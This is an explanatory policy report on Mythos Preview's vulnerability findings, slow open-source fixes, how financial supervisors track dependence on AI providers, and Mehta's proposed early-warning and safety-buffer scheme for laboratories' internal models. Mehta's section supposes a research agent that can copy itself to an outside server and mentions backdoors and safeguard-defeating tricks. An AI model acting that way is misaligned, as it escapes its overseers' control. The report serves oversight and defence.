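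The firms had therefore found flaws that attackers were not using. Finding them could still prevent later attacks, because attackers probably developed most of the zero-day attacks of mid-2026 before Glasswing began. But there is no evidence yet of fewer attacks. Mosk calls even the fall in the share suggestive rather than established. Only eight flaws in Chinese firms' products were exploited within three months during the period he used, so the comparison relies on very little data. The counts could rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate rise or fall.

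### Weaknesses in the comparison

Anthropic picked companies that make some of the world's most important software. These 13 firms also have large security teams and money to spend, so they might have pulled ahead of Chinese firms even without early access. To check for this, Mosk repeated the analysis as if the launch had happened a year earlier, and found no effect. He also found no significant divergence between the two groups in the months before the 13 firms got access.

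The divergence may have begun with an earlier model, though. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 to the public in February, and Chinese firms could not use it either. When Mosk allows for this, the increase he attributes to Mythos falls from about 120 percent to about 63 percent. The adjustment may overcorrect, because it also removes growth in March, when launch partners were already using Mythos.

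Chinese firms are also a poor comparison for Microsoft and Apple in other ways. Two router makers, Tenda and TOTOLINK, account for more than 40 percent of the Chinese group's flaws. Chinese law requires companies to report flaws to a ministry within two days and restricts what anyone may tell organisations abroad. These rules have been in force since 2021, so they would distort the result only if China had applied them more strictly after the launch. Mosk found no sign of that. The number of flaws Chinese companies published themselves rose from 46 to 62 a month, although public databases would not show flaws that the authorities kept secret.

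The increase is only about 40 percent when measured against the 26 large firms, and it is borderline statistically significant by the study's standard test. The short window probably explains part of the gap, since the effect against Chinese firms was also smaller in the first two months. Some of the 26 may also have been among the unnamed organisations that got Mythos in April. Anthropic later described the results of one firm in the comparison group, Cloudflare, which handles a large share of internet traffic.

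A count of public disclosures also misses much of the benefit to firms like Cloudflare, which can often repair their own servers without telling anyone. Within about a month, Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs with Mythos Preview, 400 of them serious. But in Mosk's data it published no flaws in April and May, and about one a month over the summer. JPMorganChase, the only bank among the launch partners, has no recorded flaws in the study.

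The record also does not show whether anyone installed the fixes. A hospital remains vulnerable until it installs an update, even if Microsoft wrote the update quickly.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Epoch AI (2026) found the same surge but did not try to isolate its cause. The 21 major software organisations in its count published about 1,550 high- and critical-severity flaws in June and 2,500 in July. Their record for any month before Mythos Preview was about 490. Epoch AI cautions that greater interest in finding bugs may explain part of the increase.

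The surge also went well beyond the firms with early access. According to Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), which covers the whole CVE list, the monthly total rose from 4,275 in January to 17,223 in November. From June to September it averaged about 11,200, about 7,400 more than the pre-launch average. By Mosk's counts, the 13 firms account for only about a fifth of that increase. Later Glasswing members and people using public models may be responsible for some of the rest.

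According to Anthropic's figures, which cover flaws not yet published, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by 22 May. Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 extra disclosures a month from the 13 firms, across all severities. The two figures cover different organisations, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that finding flaws had become much easier than fixing them.

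Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. By May the model had flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them as serious. Security firms and Anthropic staff checked 1,752 of the flaws rated serious and found that 91 percent were real, but only 62 percent were as serious as the model had estimated. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had fixed 75. Some maintainers, many of them volunteers, asked Anthropic to slow down.

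Anthropic (2026) says that by 2 November it had reported 5,087 flaws of all kinds to 680 projects and knew of fixes for 629, or about 12 percent. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), VulnCheck, a company that sells security data, counted only 217 findings marked as fixed. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and recorded 15 more fixes. Both totals of fixes are low, and some of the difference between them may be because maintainers sometimes repair a flaw without announcing it.

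The smaller total, 217 fixes, comes from Anthropic's scans of open-source code and leaves out what members repaired in their own products. Mozilla alone fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox after testing Mythos Preview on it. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) nevertheless presents the 217 fixes as the result of Project Glasswing as a whole.

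A simple cost model from Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, helps explain the backlog. It divides the work into producing reports, checking them, preparing fixes, and reviewing and releasing those fixes:

cost per fixed flaw = total cost of all four steps ÷ (number of reports × share that are real)

Suppose a model produces 100 reports for $50 each, and half describe real flaws. Checking costs $300 a report. For each real flaw, preparing a fix costs $500, and reviewing and releasing it costs $800. The total is $100,000 for 50 fixes, or $2,000 each. If the model became free to use, each fix would still cost $1,900. Cheaper discovery helps little once people's time is the main expense, and bad reports add to that expense because someone has to check them too. VulnCheck says that curl's maintainers rejected 19 of 34 published reports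 from Anthropic's scanner.

Volunteer maintainers usually lack the engineers that a large company can assign to a backlog of vulnerability reports. Anthropic has funded help for maintainers, which may now improve security more than further scanning would.

### The case for a head start

Attackers and defenders search the same code, so a defender who finds and fixes a flaw first denies it to every attacker, including those who would have found it years later. Equally capable models were going to spread whatever Anthropic did, so the realistic choice was who would have one first. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April, criminals would have got it on the same day as Microsoft. Attackers would have had the advantage, because they need only one usable flaw, while a software maker has to find the flaws, write fixes that break nothing else and get them to users. Serious flaws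 that Mythos Preview found in open-source code took two weeks to patch on average.

Outsiders benefit too. A clinic in Kenya that runs Windows gets the same update as a bank in New York, without applying for anything. Mythos Preview also found a flaw in wolfSSL, a library that billions of devices use to encrypt their connections. An attacker could have used the flaw to set up a fake bank website that looked genuine. The maintainers have fixed it, and devices that received the update are now safer.

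Access would not have helped most of those owners much anyway, at least with this kind of flaw. Only Microsoft can change Windows for everyone. A clinic that found a flaw in Windows would have to report it and wait, and if a thousand clinics found the same flaw, they would mostly give Microsoft duplicate reports to read. When so few companies can repair the software that everyone uses, it is reasonable to give them the best tools first.

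This is a good argument, and Mosk's results partly support it. The 13 firms found many flaws that attackers had not been using, and attackers did not visibly exploit the extra disclosures. But the argument assumes that companies fix the flaws they find and that users install the fixes. The open-source figures cast doubt on the first assumption. If Mythos Preview could find a flaw in May and nobody has repaired it by December, an attacker with a comparable model can probably find it too.

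A head start can temporarily make things worse for users who are slow to update. Attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw that was fixed, then target people still running the old one. Mosk cites earlier research in which attacks on a flaw rose by several orders of magnitude after its disclosure. In his own data, the number of Glasswing firms' flaws with publicly available attack code rose by about two thirds, roughly in line with the rise in disclosures. Attackers' use of that code did not rise noticeably within three months, but an organisation that updates once a year could still be attacked later.

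### Smaller firms, poorer countries and foreign banks

Shared fixes do least for organisations that rely on software few others use. A small company that sells booking software to dentists has no large software maker to find its flaws. Independent researchers who moved away from Glasswing firms' code may help, but they are unlikely to examine such a niche product. Public models can find many flaws, though not the hardest ones. Pesoli and colleagues argue that defenders should also use open-weight models, so that their security does not depend on a few companies' prices and access decisions.

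Adrian and colleagues describe a growing "global security divide" between rich and poorer countries. Banks in poorer countries run much of the same software as banks in rich ones and are exposed to the same flaws, but they have fewer security staff, less access to advanced defensive tools and regulators with smaller budgets. The head start therefore protects them less. They may be late to install fixes for shared software, and they rely more on custom financial software from small suppliers, which tends to go unrepaired for longer and which no Glasswing member is checking.

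Adrian and colleagues note that AI is less effective against custom software, and that banks can partly compensate with other controls, such as closer transaction monitoring. They expect the divide to matter more as attackers' tools spread. Because computing power is scarce in these countries, they would direct advanced AI tools first to the suppliers whose financial software is weakest and most critical.

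Central bankers took Mythos seriously from the start. Mosk recalls that the chair of the Federal Reserve warned the heads of the largest banks about it and that the governor of the Bank of England said it might "crack the whole cyber risk world open." The president of the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, has called for wider access.

Banks outside the United States have a fair complaint. JPMorganChase could use Mythos Preview on its own systems from the start, while a bank in Frankfurt outside the programme had to wait for other companies' fixes and test its own payment software with weaker tools. Nobody has measured how much that advantage was worth. Mosk's study cannot show this because neither JPMorganChase nor the five large American banks in his comparison group published any flaws. Anthropic gives one example, in which Mythos Preview helped a partner bank stop a fraudulent transfer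 of $1.5 million.

Financial stability gives central bankers a stronger reason than fairness to want wider access. The damage from a successful attack on a bank outside the programme could spread to the banks inside it. But giving the full model to every bank would create thousands more places from which someone could steal or misuse it, and many small banks lack the staff to act on what it finds.

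Organisations can now apply for access themselves. This helps a bank in Frankfurt more than a bank in a poor country, which may have no security team to list on its application. If Anthropic selected applicants by how many people an attack on them could harm, as it largely did for Glasswing, a small company whose software runs the accounts of 200 banks across Africa would have a stronger claim to access than another large bank in New York.

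## Tracking who depends on which AI provider

A developer can give priority to a company whose software runs 200 banks only if somebody knows that those banks depend on it. Supervisors likewise need to know who uses an AI provider's model, what for, and what could replace it, so that they can judge how much harm its loss would do. Financial supervisors have collected such information about loans for decades, and those in the EU have collected it about technology suppliers since 2025. For AI, Adrian and colleagues describe the work as still at an early stage, with few standard measures and coverage that varies by country.

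### How supervisors track loans

A bank's exposure to a borrower is roughly what the bank would lose if the borrower failed and repaid nothing. Under the Basel Committee's standard on large exposures, a bank must tell its supervisor about its 20 largest exposures and any others worth at least 10 percent of its core capital, which is mostly shareholders' money and retained profits. No exposure may exceed 25 percent of core capital. A bank with €40 billion of core capital can lend any one company at most €10 billion. If that company failed, the bank would still have at least three quarters of its core capital.

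A company could get around the limit by borrowing through subsidiaries, so the bank has to add up its loans to all the companies under one owner. It must also treat borrowers that are likely to fail together as one borrower. Suppose a bank lends 20 percent of its core capital to each of five parts makers. Each loan is within the limit. But if all five sell almost everything they make to the same carmaker, the carmaker's collapse could cost the bank all its core capital. The five loans therefore count as a single exposure, which is four times the limit.

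Similar rules apply to investment funds. Above a small threshold, a bank that invests in a fund must find out what the fund owns and count those assets as its own exposures. If it can't find out, it must assign the money to an "unknown client" and treat all such money as lent to a single borrower, so it can't appear diversified by failing to ask what its funds own.

The 25 percent limit protects each bank individually. Ten banks could each lend 24 percent of their core capital to the same company without breaking the rule, and its failure would weaken all ten. Central banks look for such clusters with network maps. They fill in a grid with a row for each lender and a column for each borrower, and each column's total shows how much the system has lent to that borrower. They can then assume that one borrower fails, deduct the losses from its lenders' capital, check whether any lender fails,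 and repeat until no more lenders fail.

A technology supplier usually owes a bank nothing, so it would not appear in a grid of loans. Supervisors therefore need other measures. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions. Its *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) treats an AI service as critical if its failure could seriously damage a financial firm's viability, key operations or ability to meet its main legal duties. Substitutability is how easily the firm could replace the service. A supplier endangers the whole system when many firms use it for critical services and none could replace it quickly.

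### Ten banks and one model

Suppose a country has ten banks, and the supervisor asks each whether it has a contract with the developer of Model A. Four say yes. Three others use fraud-detection software that relies on Model A. Seven banks therefore depend on the model, but the supervisor has counted only four. To find the other three, the supervisor has to ask every bank what software its important services run on, and then ask the software vendors which models they use.

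The last three banks buy Model B from another developer. If both models run in the same cloud company's data centres, an outage there would affect all ten banks. The number of banks that depend on each model can also change without any bank acting. If the fraud-software vendor switches to Model B, four banks will depend on Model A and six on Model B, and some of the banks may not know about the change.

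If the vendor refuses to name its model, the supervisor could borrow the "unknown client" rule, record three banks as depending on an unknown model, and plan for the possibility that it is Model A. This would also give banks a reason to press their vendors to name the model.

Supervisors could also measure how concentrated the market is. Competition authorities do this with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares. For three suppliers with 50, 30 and 20 percent of the market, it is

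50² + 30² + 20² = 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800

A monopoly would score 10,000, and under American merger guidelines, a market that scores above 1,800 is highly concentrated. This market's score of 3,800 makes it as concentrated as one with about 2.6 suppliers of equal size (10,000 divided by 3,800).

The index leaves out what customers use each supplier for. The supplier with 20 percent might screen every card payment in the country while the one with 50 percent mostly helps staff write emails. It also counts the suppliers as independent. If the supplier with 30 percent only resells the largest supplier's model, the real shares are 80 and 20 percent, and the index rises to 6,800. The index also doesn't show how long switching would take, or whether each bank uses several suppliers or relies on one.

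### The EU's register of technology contracts

The EU has gone furthest in collecting such data. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025 to banks, insurers and most other financial firms. Each firm must keep a register of its contracts for IT services and make it available to its supervisor. Where a contract supports a critical or important function, such as payments, the firm must also list the subcontractors the service depends on. It must record how hard the supplier would be to replace, what would happen if the service stopped, and whether there is an exit plan.

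DORA's register could therefore reveal the three hidden banks in the example if their fraud software supports an important function and the vendor discloses its subcontractor. But the register lists contracts, and a bank can download an open-weight model without signing one. The FSB points out that pre-trained models often come without a formal contract and still create risk. A flaw in a downloaded model would affect every bank that runs it. DORA's original reporting templates also had a fixed list of service types, with entries for cloud software and data analysis but none for AI models, so a supervisor could not simply filter the register for AI.

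The EU's banking, insurance and securities agencies combine the registers and designate the suppliers critical to the whole sector. They consider how many firms a supplier's failure would affect, how large those firms are, whether they include systemically important banks, which functions rely on the supplier, and how hard it would be to switch. The process depends heavily on what customers say about their own supplier, unlike the designation of banks by score.

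One of the three agencies then oversees each designated supplier directly. It can demand documents, inspect premises and make recommendations on matters such as security and subcontracting. A supplier that withholds information can face daily penalties of up to 1 percent of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. The recommendations are not binding, but a supplier that rejects one has to explain why. As a last resort, national supervisors can order financial firms to stop using the supplier's service.

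The agencies published their first list, of 19 companies, in November 2025. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all develop AI models, were on it through their cloud businesses, but OpenAI and Anthropic were not. Oversight could therefore depend on how a bank buys a model. A bank that uses Claude through Amazon's cloud has a contract with a designated supplier, while one that buys the same model from Anthropic does not.

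### The UK regime

The UK's regime for critical third parties has also been in force since January 2025. The Treasury can designate a supplier if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. A designated supplier must report serious incidents, test whether it could keep its services running through severe disruption, and assess its own compliance every year. Regulators can give it binding directions and restrict it from serving financial firms.

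British regulators therefore have more power over a designated supplier than the EU agencies do, but they cannot designate one themselves. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee complained that the Treasury had designated no companies in the regime's first year, and said it wanted the most important AI and cloud providers designated by the end of 2026. At the time of the complaint, neither regime had designated any company whose main business was developing AI models.

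The delay matters because most of these duties begin only after designation. A financial firm still has to manage its own contract with an undesignated AI developer, but even a big bank has much less leverage over the developer than a regulator acting for the whole sector.

### What the Financial Stability Board would measure

The FSB published its indicators in October 2025, at the request of South Africa, which then chaired the G20 group of large economies. Some measure adoption, such as inventories of AI uses sorted by financial activity, type of AI and importance. Where supervisors cannot get direct data, they could use patents, job advertisements and technology spending, although these show interest in AI better than dependence on it. For dependence on suppliers, the main indicators are these:

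| What a supervisor wants to know | Possible indicators |
|---|---|
| How much firms use outside AI | Share of AI applications that third parties implement; share of bought-in software that relies on AI |
| How critical it is | Registers of critical AI services; AI suppliers named in banks' recovery and resolution plans |
| How concentrated it is | Number of critical services that rely on one supplier or closely connected suppliers |
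| How easily firms could replace it | Cost and time to switch; number of competing suppliers |
| How important the dependent firms are | Number of systemically important firms, and share of the sector's assets, that rely on outside AI for critical operations |

Measuring the share of purchased software that relies on AI would reveal the three hidden banks, but this indicator is among the hardest to collect because a bank may not know what is inside the software it buys.

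The report's case study of generative AI divides the supply chain into five layers: chips, cloud computing, training data, pre-trained models and applications. Chips are the most concentrated layer. Most financial firms never buy chips themselves, but they depend on chip suppliers through their cloud providers. Some technology companies now operate in several layers, which makes their products convenient but harder to leave. Many firms have to buy access to models because they lack the money and staff to train comparable ones.

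The best numbers in the case study come from surveys by the Bank of England and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority. Third parties implemented 33 percent of AI uses in British financial services in 2024, up from 17 percent in 2022. The three most common model providers made up 44 percent of those that firms named, up from 18 percent, though this share doesn't measure how heavily firms relied on each provider. Firms rated only about 16 percent of third-party uses as highly important to their business, so they could manage without many of these tools. These figures predate the capable AI agents of 2026.

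Researchers can also measure dependence by observing what changes when a service goes down. The FSB cites a 2024 working paper by Cheng, Lin and Zhao, who found that ChatGPT outages were associated with trading volumes, price swings and the gap between buying and selling prices. This method can reveal users that surveys missed, but only after a failure, and it cannot show which firms caused the change in trading.

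### The gaps supervisors admit

The FSB also surveyed its members and received 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Most collected data on AI adoption, but fewer than half did so every year and none did so more often. Developers release new models every few months, so a yearly survey could miss several generations.

Few authorities assessed how critical AI services were, and those that did mostly relied on firms' own judgement. The FSB found little evidence that anyone was studying in depth how easily firms could replace these services. Because definitions differ, some banks report a model they bought and then modified as a third-party model, while others report it as their own, so two banks with the same dependence can give opposite answers. Surveys generally do not go to the AI suppliers, many of which are outside financial supervisors'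 authority.

Some of these gaps were already known. BIS's *Financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* (2025), which summarizes a 2024 FSB report, named the speed of innovation and limited data on AI uptake as the two main obstacles to monitoring.

### Advice to firms in 2026

The FSB's next project, a June consultation paper titled *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), addressed financial firms instead of their supervisors. It offered a "menu" of 12 voluntary practices. The twelfth asks firms to manage the risks of using outside AI suppliers, including supply-chain concentration and business continuity. The FSB (2026) said that it had not developed the practices to address the recent risks from frontier models, but that some would help.

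In its *Response to Consultation*, Better Markets, an American group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, objected that a document addressed to individual firms cannot manage a risk that no single firm can see. It asked for sector-wide monitoring of which models, data and providers firms share. It also doubted that firms can keep complete inventories of their own AI use once AI is part of ordinary software. The Cyber Risk Institute, an industry body, likewise wrote that practices for individual firms might not fully address concentration among suppliers. The point is probably right, given that both a campaign group and an industry body make it.

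In August the FSB (2026) published a letter to G20 finance ministers from its chair, Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey. He called cyber risk the most immediate concern about frontier AI, asked governments to support the safe release of models as a priority, and stressed the need for critical technology suppliers to be resilient. The FSB (2026) summary of the letter also includes his warning that frontier AI could change the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk enough to undermine confidence across the market. The letter came after the June order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, so supervisors had a recent example of a supplier suddenly becoming unavailable.

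The final version of the practices appeared on 15 October. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) reports that the final version added material on AI agents, documentation, transparency and third-party risks but remained voluntary. Basar's *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins* (2026) reports that safe adoption of AI will stay on the FSB's agenda in 2027. So far, the FSB has suggested what supervisors could measure and what firms could do, but it has not required anyone to report which models they use.

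### A register for dual-use access

Concentrated access to dual-use AI needs a wider register than DORA's. It should cover hospitals, power companies and software makers as well as banks, and it should show who holds a dangerous capability as well as who depends on it. Four invented entries show what it might contain:

| Holder | Capability and how it gets it | Vital service that relies on it | Replacement | Time before serious harm |
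|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment network | Restricted cyber model, direct from the developer | Checking code before updates | Another developer's cyber model, in three weeks | Weeks |
| Hospital group | Same model, through a security vendor | Detecting intrusions | A rival vendor's product, which runs the same model | Days |
| Bank | Public model, through fraud software | Screening card payments | Older software, in two hours | Minutes |
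| Security testing firm | Restricted cyber model with exploit writing | None directly | Not needed | None |

This register includes the testing firm because a thief could use its account to attack others. A register that tracked only dependence would omit the firm, since nothing vital stops if it loses the model. The hospital group appears to have a replacement vendor, but its entry shows that switching would not help if the model itself became unavailable.

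The last column is necessary because people depend on defensive tools differently from other services. If a bank's fraud software stops, the bank has to decide within minutes whether to block payments or let them through unchecked. If a payment network loses the model that checks its code, payments continue, but new flaws go unnoticed. An outage report would show no disruption, even though the network becomes less safe every week.

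No single organisation could fill in all the columns. Developers know which users they have approved and how those who applied directly said they would use the model. Users know which of their services rely on the model, and security vendors know which customers they serve with it. The register's keeper should therefore collect reports from both suppliers and users and compare them, as a central bank can compare what a lender and a borrower report about the same loan. If a vendor lists a hospital that has not listed the vendor's model, the hospital probably doesn't know it depends on that model.

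The keeper also needs a common identifier for each model and version, since the same model can be sold under several names. Financial authorities had a similar problem in 2008, when they struggled to add up exposures to Lehman Brothers' many subsidiaries. They later introduced a standard 20-character code for each legal entity. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 would each need a code because their safeguards differ, and the model they share would need a third.

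Financial supervisors can compel banks to report but not hospitals or water companies. A government would have to give the task of tracking to an authority that covers every sector, or have each sector's regulator collect its own data and share it. The FSB already encourages financial authorities to exchange information with other authorities in their own countries. Reports should be updated after events such as a new approval or a vendor changing its model, because a yearly return would soon be out of date.

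### Whether a numerical limit could work

A bank can compare a loan with its capital because both are amounts of money and the capital absorbs the loss. Dependence on an AI model has no agreed unit. Spending is easy to measure, but neither spending nor the number of requests reliably shows how much a bank depends on a model. A bank might spend 2 percent of its AI budget on the model that screens every card payment and 60 percent on one that helps programmers.

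A regulator could instead limit the share of a bank's critical functions that rely on one provider. But that share depends on how the bank divides up its work. If one of its four critical functions uses the provider, the share is 25 percent. If the bank splits the other three into nine smaller functions, the share falls to 10 percent, though the bank relies on the provider as much as before.

Time is a better unit. British rules already require banks to set, for each important service, the longest disruption they could tolerate. A regulator could compare this with the time needed to replace the model:

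replacement time ÷ longest tolerable disruption ≤ 1

If a bank's payment service can tolerate one day without its model and switching to another takes ten, the ratio is 10 and the bank breaks the limit. The bank could comply by keeping a second model ready or preparing staff to do the work manually. If an internal research tool can tolerate 30 days without its model and switching takes ten, the ratio is one third. Like the rule for loans, the limit compares a possible loss with the bank's ability to bear it.

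Banks would estimate both numbers themselves and have a reason to be optimistic, so supervisors would have to test some of the claims. The limit would also share the main weakness of the rule for loans, which is that it applies to one bank at a time. Suppose all seven banks that use Model A name Model B as their replacement, but Model B's developer has spare computing power for only two of them. Each bank would meet the limit on its own, but if Model A failed, five would be left without a replacement. A supervisor with a register could discover this by counting the banks that name Model B.

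A cap on each provider's share of the whole market would more directly address many organizations' dependence on the same provider. But a cap of 25 percent requires at least four suppliers, and in April 2026 only Mythos Preview could finish AISI's simulated company network. Such a cap would have forced defenders to use weaker tools or none. A cap makes more sense for ordinary services that several models can perform equally well. For scarce defensive capabilities, a limit on replacement time might also be impossible to meet at first, in which case a regulator could do little more than record the dependence and ask for other protections.

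### The register as a target

An attacker who obtained the register would learn which organisations have accounts worth stealing, which vital services would fail without a particular model, and which of those services have no replacement for it. A similar breach happened in January 2024, when hackers broke into a system where the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency kept security plans and vulnerability assessments for chemical plants. The agency found no evidence that they had copied the data, but it had to warn the plants that the hackers might have seen it.

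Attackers can already find some of the information in the register. Anthropic published the names of Glasswing's launch partners, and job advertisements often reveal what software a company uses. A supervisor has to find all the important weak points, including those inside vendors' products, while an attacker needs only one. The register therefore helps the supervisor more than the attacker as long as it stays secret. The columns on vital services and replacements are the most dangerous to disclose.

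American law already protects a comparable register by barring federal agencies from revealing, under freedom-of-information requests, which laboratory holds which dangerous pathogens or where it is. A government could add a technical protection by keeping the AI register in two parts. One would list holders and their capabilities under code numbers, and the other would list the vital services under the same numbers. A separate office would hold the key to the organisations' names, so a thief would have to break into several systems to get a useful target list. Supervisors could still count how many services rely on each model without knowing the names, but they would need to practise combining the parts quickly, because in an emergency they would have to know within minutes whom to call.

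The public could see totals, such as the number of vital services that rely on each provider. Even totals can reveal too much in a small country. If the country has only one payment network, a published table showing one payment network without a replacement identifies the target.

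## Safety buffers, stress tests and early warning

Knowing which hospitals and banks rely on a model does not protect them when the model fails or someone uses it against them. To prepare for trouble, financial regulators make banks hold buffers and rehearse crises in stress tests, and they collect early warnings. Mehta adapts buffers and early warning to AI. Since July the US government has also run an early-warning body, though it handles software flaws, not dangers in AI models.

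### How a bank's buffer absorbs a loss

Suppose a bank has €100 billion of assets: €20 billion in government bonds, €50 billion in mortgages and €30 billion in loans to companies. Depositors supplied €95 billion of the money and the owners supplied €5 billion, which is the bank's capital. If companies fail to repay €3 billion, the assets shrink to €97 billion and the capital to €2 billion, but the bank can still repay every depositor. A loss of €6 billion would leave it €1 billion short.

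The capital a bank needs depends on how risky its assets are. Regulators give each type of asset a risk weight, for example 0 percent for a safe government's bonds, 30 percent for a typical mortgage and 100 percent for a loan to a company without a credit rating. This bank's risk-weighted assets are

(0 × 20) + (0.3 × 50) + (1 × 30) = €45 billion

The Basel rules set a minimum of 4.5 percent of that figure and add a permanent buffer of 2.5 percent, so the bank needs €3.15 billion. If it sold its government bonds and lent the money to companies, it would be no larger but would need €4.55 billion. A bank that uses up part of its buffer can stay open, but it must limit dividends and bonuses until it has rebuilt the buffer.

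The counter-cyclical buffer comes on top and changes with the economy. Banks tend to lend too freely in a boom, so regulators compare total credit, as a percentage of the country's annual output, with its long-term trend. When credit is 2 percentage points above trend, the guide suggests starting to raise the buffer, and at 10 points above trend it suggests 2.5 percent. In between, the rate rises in a straight line:

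suggested rate = 2.5% × (gap − 2) ÷ 8

A gap of 6 points gives a buffer of 1.25 percent, or about €560 million for this bank. Regulators can depart from the guide but have to explain their decisions. They usually give banks a year's notice of an increase, but they can cut the buffer at once. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the Bank of England cut its buffer rate from 1 percent to zero so that banks could absorb losses and keep lending.

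### Mehta's reporting chain

Mehta's proposal covers the models that developers use inside their own companies and leaves external releases for a later phase. They usually use their strongest models internally before anyone outside does, and most product rules do not apply until release.

The early-warning part has three roles, which Mehta takes from a 2024 proposal by the Federation of American Scientists. A finder notices a danger, a coordinator decides how serious it is, and a group of defenders acts on it.

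Suppose a tester hired by a laboratory discovers that the laboratory's research agent can copy itself to an outside server. The tester, as the finder, sends the coordinator a standard report with the evidence, describing where the laboratory uses the agent, who has access to it and how well the laboratory monitors it. Finders can also be the laboratory's own staff, independent researchers or government testers. They report signs that a model is escaping control, dangerous dual-use capabilities, thefts and other security breaches, and alignment failures such as hidden backdoors.

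The coordinator ranks the report by how much damage the model could do, whether anything has already gone wrong and whether other laboratories have reported something similar. It then passes the report to one of four groups of defenders, which cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, loss of control, and theft or sabotage. Each group has agreed in advance what to do first, such as cutting the agent off from the network. The groups include government and outside experts. Laboratory staff also serve in rotation, but they step aside when the case concerns their employer.

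For the United States, Mehta suggests that the Commerce Department's export-control bureau receive the reports and CAISI do the technical work. Neither can currently force a laboratory to report, so the scheme would start as a voluntary pilot.

A coordinator can also detect shared weaknesses that no single laboratory can see. If the same trick defeats the safeguards of two laboratories' models within one reporting period, that suggests the models share a weakness, perhaps because the laboratories trained them on similar data or use the same software to run their agents. The coordinator could then warn a third laboratory before anyone tries the trick there.

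### Three measures of risk and testing

The second part of Mehta's proposal sets the size of the safety buffer required for each model. The buffer consists of extra testing, outside audits, isolation from networks and limits on how fast the laboratory may expand the model's use.

**Compute at risk** estimates how much damage a misbehaving model could do. The formula is

compute at risk = *C* × *A* × *R*

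where *C* is the computing used in training, *A* is the model's autonomy and *R* is its reach, meaning how many users and systems it could affect. Autonomy and reach run from 0 to 1, and 1 stands for the most autonomous or most widely used system in the industry.

Mehta's worked example is Model X, a research agent that about 400 of a laboratory's staff use. It took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train. It has many tools and a long memory but cannot put its own code into service, so its autonomy is 0.70. Its reach is 0.15, which is higher than the number of users would suggest, because the agent can write to a system that feeds the laboratory's products. The result is

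3 × 10²⁶ × 0.70 × 0.15 = 3.15 × 10²⁵

In this example, the strictest tier starts at 5 × 10²⁵. The laboratory has disclosed only some of the agent's tools, so the agent's autonomy could be as high as 0.85 and its reach as high as 0.25. Mehta uses those upper values, which give about 6.4 × 10²⁵ and put Model X in the strictest tier, though it would otherwise seem to fall below it. A laboratory that discloses more therefore has a chance of a lighter requirement.

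Like a footprint score, the formula understates the danger of theft. If the laboratory cut Model X's reach to 0.01 by locking it away, the estimate would fall to 2.1 × 10²⁴, far below the strictest tier. But a thief could give a stolen copy as much reach as he liked. Mehta sets a minimum reach for highly capable models so that a locked-away one does not count as harmless, but does not say how high the minimum should be. For a model like Mythos Preview, it would have to reflect the reach a thief could give it.

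**Weighted red-team hours** measure how thoroughly experts have tried to make the model misbehave. Each tester's hours are multiplied by two weights, one for independence from the laboratory and one for access to the model:

weighted hours = sum of (hours × independence × access)

Full access to the model's internal workings counts as 1.0, permission to retrain it as 0.7, ordinary use with higher limits as 0.4 and ordinary use alone as 0.2. With invented inputs, the calculation looks like this:

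| Testers | Hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory's own staff | 400 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 120 |
| Outside institute | 200 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 40 |
| Total | 600 | | | 160 |

The institute's hours count for little because its testers can only send requests to the model. If the laboratory gave them full access, their 200 hours would count in full and the total would double to 320 with no extra testing. This gives laboratories a more direct reason to open their models to outside testers than most other proposals do.

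**The robustness score** also runs from 0 to 1. It measures how consistently a model refuses dangerous requests, follows its rules and uses its tools with restraint, even under attack or in unfamiliar situations. Mehta gives no formula for combining these results. If they were averaged, a model that scored 0.95 for refusals, 0.95 for following rules and 0.35 for restraint with tools would get 0.75, which is the pass mark in the worked example. If the lowest of the three were used instead, the model would fail.

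Model X fails both other measures, with 588 weighted hours against a required 1,000 and a robustness score of 0.62. The laboratory would have to isolate it further, stop it from writing to the product system until an outside audit, give it no new users or tools, and pay for independent testing.

Mehta also proposes a counter-cyclical buffer, which would tighten requirements when the whole industry is advancing quickly and relax them when it slows. The coordinator would track how fast total compute at risk was rising across the most important laboratories, rather than credit growth. That total would not reflect the change if every laboratory gave its agents twice as much freedom, because autonomy and reach are measured against the industry's leaders. Mehta would also track scores on standard tests of AI agents, which should reflect at least some of that change and may prove to be the more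 useful signal.

### What testing hours cannot do

A bank's capital absorbs its losses. When the example bank lost €3 billion, its capital fell by €3 billion and its depositors lost nothing. If attackers use a stolen model to shut down a hospital, the thousand hours experts spent testing the model don't cover the hospital's losses or restore its systems. Testing can make an accident less likely, but it doesn't reduce the harm afterwards as capital does. Capital also gives a bank's owners a reason to be careful, because their money is at risk. A laboratory's testing budget doesn't create the same incentive, because the money is spent whether or not anything goes wrong.

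Isolation works more like capital, because an agent that misbehaves on an isolated network can damage only that network. Precautions at the organisations an attacker might hit also work more like capital. Adrian and colleagues recommend that financial firms limit how far an intruder can move through their systems and prepare to recover quickly. On this view, much of the buffer against an AI-assisted attack should be in hospitals and banks, in the form of separate networks, tested backups and staff who can work on paper for a few days.

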